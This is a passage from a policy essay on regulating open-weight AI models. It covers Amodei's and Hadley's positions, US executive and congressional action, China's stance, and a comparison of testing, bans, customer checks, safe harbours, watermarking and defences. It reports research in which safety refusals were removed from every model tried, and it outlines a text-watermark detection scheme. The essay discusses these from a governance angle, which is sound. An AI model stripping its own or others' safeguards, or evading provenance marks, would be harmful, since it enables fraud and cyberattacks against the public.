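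Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's site. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American firms from using Chinese models would not address his main fears, because an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret, and cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

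Amodei's position is closer to restriction than it sounds. He says that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, but he doesn't say what should happen if a model fails. If a closed model fails, the company can add stronger filters. Nobody can make users of an open model keep its filters, so unless the developer can remove the danger by retraining, the only effective response is to keep the weights private. A mandatory test with consequences would therefore amount to a conditional ban on releasing the most capable open models.

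Adam Hadley, who directs the terrorism benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion, though he is much more favorable to open models. He counts them among the most valuable developments in the field because they let states and institutions that will never train a leading model run one under their own law. But he thinks any developer planning to publish a leading model should first try to remove its safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he suggests a limited release or none.

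Hadley says he knows of no major open release that has published such a test, though OpenAI's 2025 tests of an altered gpt-oss come at least very close. His rule is also stricter than it looks. Hossain and colleagues removed the refusals from all 21 models they tried, so for now practically every open model meets its condition about removable safeguards. The decision then depends entirely on which models count as highly capable, and Hadley does not set a threshold.

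### Washington's exemption

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Biden had asked for the report in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The open models available at the time of the report were far weaker than Kimi K3.

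On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. The order bars using any of this to require a licence for publishing models.

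The order does not mention open weights. The exemption for open models appeared two months later, in the framework officials wrote to carry out the order. The White House did not plan to publish that framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the framework, reports that it covers only closed models and disclaims any restriction on open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. Officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

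If the review is meant to catch dangerous models before it is too late, exempting open models is backwards, because a company can still withdraw a closed model after release. The exemption makes more sense if the review is meant as an early warning. Closed models usually gain new abilities first, and CAISI's results put open models about four months behind in hacking, so testing a closed model today suggests what anyone may be able to download a few months later. A voluntary review was unlikely to attract Chinese labs. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

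Congress has taken an interest since April 2026. Late that month House members attended a demonstration of models without refusals, and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that the easy availability of such software was frightening, as WXXI News reported. Bills followed that take quite different approaches:

- After the attack on Hugging Face, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
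- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release and again after substantial changes. The review would last 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

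For open weights, only a power to block release would affect every copy, because a shutdown order cannot remove a file from a laptop.

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one.

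Much of Washington's activity concerns where a model comes from rather than what it will do. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use such models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carrying a Reuters report). These measures could reduce dependence on China, but they would not apply to an uncensored copy of Meta's Llama.

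Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees recommend a national initiative to build American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. The committees do not want fewer open models in general. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes another bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

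### China's position

China's government encourages open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to it. The House committees describe open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. That is the judgement of American politicians who want bans, though the public policy does show state support. In response to the American disclosure plan, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology.

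China's 2023 rule on generative AI services puts most of the responsibility on companies that offer chatbots to the public in China. It does not cover someone running a Chinese model such as Qwen on a laptop in the United States.

### Testing and staged access

Three questions help to compare the proposals: whom each measure can compel, whether it reaches copies that people already have, and whether it still works if a developer abroad publishes a similar model.

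The EU already requires testing for models that pose systemic risk, while the federal review in the United States is optional. Kimi K3 shows that testing achieves little if no one has the power to act on the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights four days later. The institutes had tested the hosted version, with its safety training intact, so they did not learn what the model would do after someone altered it.

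Testing cannot control copies that are already public, but open weights make them easy to keep testing. A government can download a foreign model and examine it without asking the developer, then warn hospitals and software companies about what it finds. Making developers abroad test before release is harder. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he hopes for limited cooperation on biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. That is plausible for biology but less so for hacking, where a government may see an advantage in having the better model.

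Staged access means giving a model to larger and larger groups before releasing it to everyone. Security firms might get it first to fix the flaws it finds, then paying customers through a monitored service, and finally anyone who downloads the weights. Two Chinese developers did a version of this in 2026, though no American rule required it. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security firms before publishing it, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before releasing the weights.

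For an open model, these stages amount to a delay, which helps only if defenders use the time. Eleven days may be enough for a large software company to patch a serious flaw, but a small hospital might not have installed the patch by then.

### Bans

A national ban on publishing dangerous weights could bind developers and repositories in that country. In the United States, developers would certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The argument is harder to make for weights because people don't read them as they read code.

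American export controls generally do not cover published technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not open ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, and in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule can slow the training of future models but has no effect on files that are already public.

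A ban on using certain models is easier to enforce when the users are companies, which authorities can find. Airbnb runs some of its customer support on Alibaba's models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its own models on an earlier version of Kimi. Cursor told the House committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. But a use ban would restrict these customer service and programming uses while missing people who use the models for fraud.

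A ban on possessing uncensored models would legally cover a copy on a fraudster's laptop. But police would find most illegal copies only after seizing a device while investigating another crime, and by then they could usually charge the owner with that crime. The ban would also make criminals of novelists and security researchers who use these models.

### Checks where the model runs

Operators that sell access to open models, often called inference providers, are in a better position than developers to stop misuse, because they deal with each customer directly. Hadley thinks they should carry out proportionate checks on customers who run models without refusals at scale. The size of the best open models makes this more practical. At 1,400 GB, Kimi K3 needs about 18 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each:

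1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5

If a card rents for $3 an hour, 18 cards cost $54 an hour. That price is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants to use the model for an afternoon, but having to give a real name might be.

The checks would apply to a model regardless of its source or release date, but not to the small models that people run at home. They also would not stop a customer from going to an operator in a country without such rules. Hadley himself warns that a company in a permissive jurisdiction could offer a powerful model without refusals to anyone with an account.

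The rule would also have to distinguish operators from companies that only rent out machines. An operator handles every prompt, while a hosting company may know only the customer's name and how much electricity the server uses. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. A similar rule for running models could reasonably require hosting companies to identify their customers and operators to do some monitoring. If it required hosting companies to read what customers did on rented servers, hospitals and law firms would lose much of the privacy that leads them to choose open models.

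### Safe harbours

Sokhansanj proposes safe harbours from liability together with "polycentric" governance, in which governments, companies and volunteer communities each make rules for the part of the system they know.

American copyright law shows how well this can work. Since 1998 it has protected websites from damages over files their users upload, provided that they remove infringing files when the copyright owner complains, among other conditions. The law doesn't force any site to join, but most large ones do because copyright damages can be ruinous. The incentive depends on what the site would otherwise risk:

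value of a safe harbour = chance of losing a lawsuit × damages avoided

A safe harbour would lead open-weight developers to take few extra precautions, because they currently have little chance of losing in court. It would be more useful for operators, who face clearer duties. It would also work for models already in circulation or from abroad, because operators would earn protection through their own filters and procedures. A modifier who publishes anonymously and has no money to lose would have no reason to take part.

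### Marking what is generated and what is genuine

Content provenance means recording where a text, image or recording came from. One method marks the output of AI models. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software that runs the model uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The reader notices nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the score is:

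z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ (½ × √all tokens)

Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A passage with 150 has a z-score of about 7, which would almost never happen by chance.

Marking AI-generated text suits a company that runs the model itself. The EU already requires providers to do it. On a laptop, the user can choose software that adds no mark. Researchers have trained marks into the weights, but further training can remove them, just as it can remove refusals. A marking requirement would therefore identify mainly the text of people who did not want to hide its origin.

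Authenticating genuine messages is more promising. A bank can sign its emails cryptographically, and the recipient's email provider can check the signature and reject forgeries that claim to come from the bank's address. This works whichever model the fraudster uses, and banks and email providers are easy to regulate. It does not help someone who receives a convincing email from an address that only looks like the bank's.

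### Defences that work whatever the model

Society can also make the misuse itself harder. The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or an uncensored copy of either.

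Fraud is the clearest case for applying control later. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 a claim. This gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. It also compensates many victims without anyone having to find the laptop that ran the model, which claims against developers, modifiers or repositories cannot do.

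Some defences take much longer to build than others. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days, so it may have enough time to prepare if open models gain a new ability a few months after closed ones. Amodei points out that defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case, as with Covid-19 vaccines. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences their customers request, which helps whichever model an attacker uses. But if a model made a dangerous virus easy to produce with widely available materials, better defences would come too late, and restricting release would be much easier to justify.

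| Measure | Whom it can compel | Copies already published | If a developer abroad publishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers that do business in the jurisdiction | No control, but anyone can test them and warn others | Little effect unless the developer wants access to that market |
| Staged access | Nobody at present; a law could make it a condition of release | No | The delay loses most of its value |
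| Ban on publishing weights | Domestic developers and repositories | No | Fails |
| Ban on use by companies or agencies | Organisations within the country | Yes, inside those organisations | Holds, but misses criminals |
| Customer checks | Domestic operators and hosting companies | Yes, if the model is too large to run at home | Holds, unless the customer goes to an operator abroad |
| Safe harbours | Nobody; they reward people who fear lawsuits | Yes, where an operator runs them | Holds for domestic operators |
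| Marking AI output | Operators | Not on a user's own computer | Holds only for domestic operators |
| Signing genuine content | Banks, publishers, email providers | Yes | Holds |
| Stronger defences | Banks, hospitals, software and DNA companies | Yes | Holds |

### What a delay buys

A possible argument for leaving release unrestricted is that most of the measures in the table that reach existing copies work without the developer. The argument for restricting it is that a developer can wait and publish later, but cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this favours waiting, as long as somebody uses the time to find out. It is a poor reason to hold back another model with 8 billion weights when dozens like it are already public.

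Opponents of restriction reply that others will publish anyway. The benefit of a delay is then limited:

time gained = whichever is shorter, the delay or the time until someone else publishes a comparable model

If an American developer has to wait 60 days for a review and a Chinese rival publishes an equally capable model after 20, the review delays attackers by 20 days, while the American developer's customers have to wait 60 days or switch to the Chinese model. People who modify models already make heavy use of Chinese ones and would probably switch too.

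The argument that rivals will publish anyway is a serious objection to a rule in one country, but every developer can use it to excuse its own release. If each publishes because the others will, open models could become dangerous through many small steps, as OpenAI's researchers warned. A rival's timetable can also change. Amodei argues that Chinese developers keep within months of the frontier through smuggled chips and distillation, so stopping both would make an American delay more useful. But he also complains that smuggling is rampant, which is a reason to doubt that this would happen soon.

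Restricting release also means deciding who still gets the model. Under the June order the government helps choose the trusted partners, and Axios reported that nobody outside knew who would qualify or whether foreign governments could. A hospital in Europe that lost Fable 5 for 19 days would have no better claim to a place on that list. The maker of the tool that automates removing refusals told NPR that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful "will lock in power structure forever". That is a fair worry about a model that only a few companies and security agencies can use without limits, but an exaggeration for laptop models, since the proposals are aimed at much larger ones.

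Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its review deadline, so officials could not block a model just by never deciding. But an understaffed agency could also let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. If the developer had published the weights, the government could not recall them, even if it finished its review a week later.
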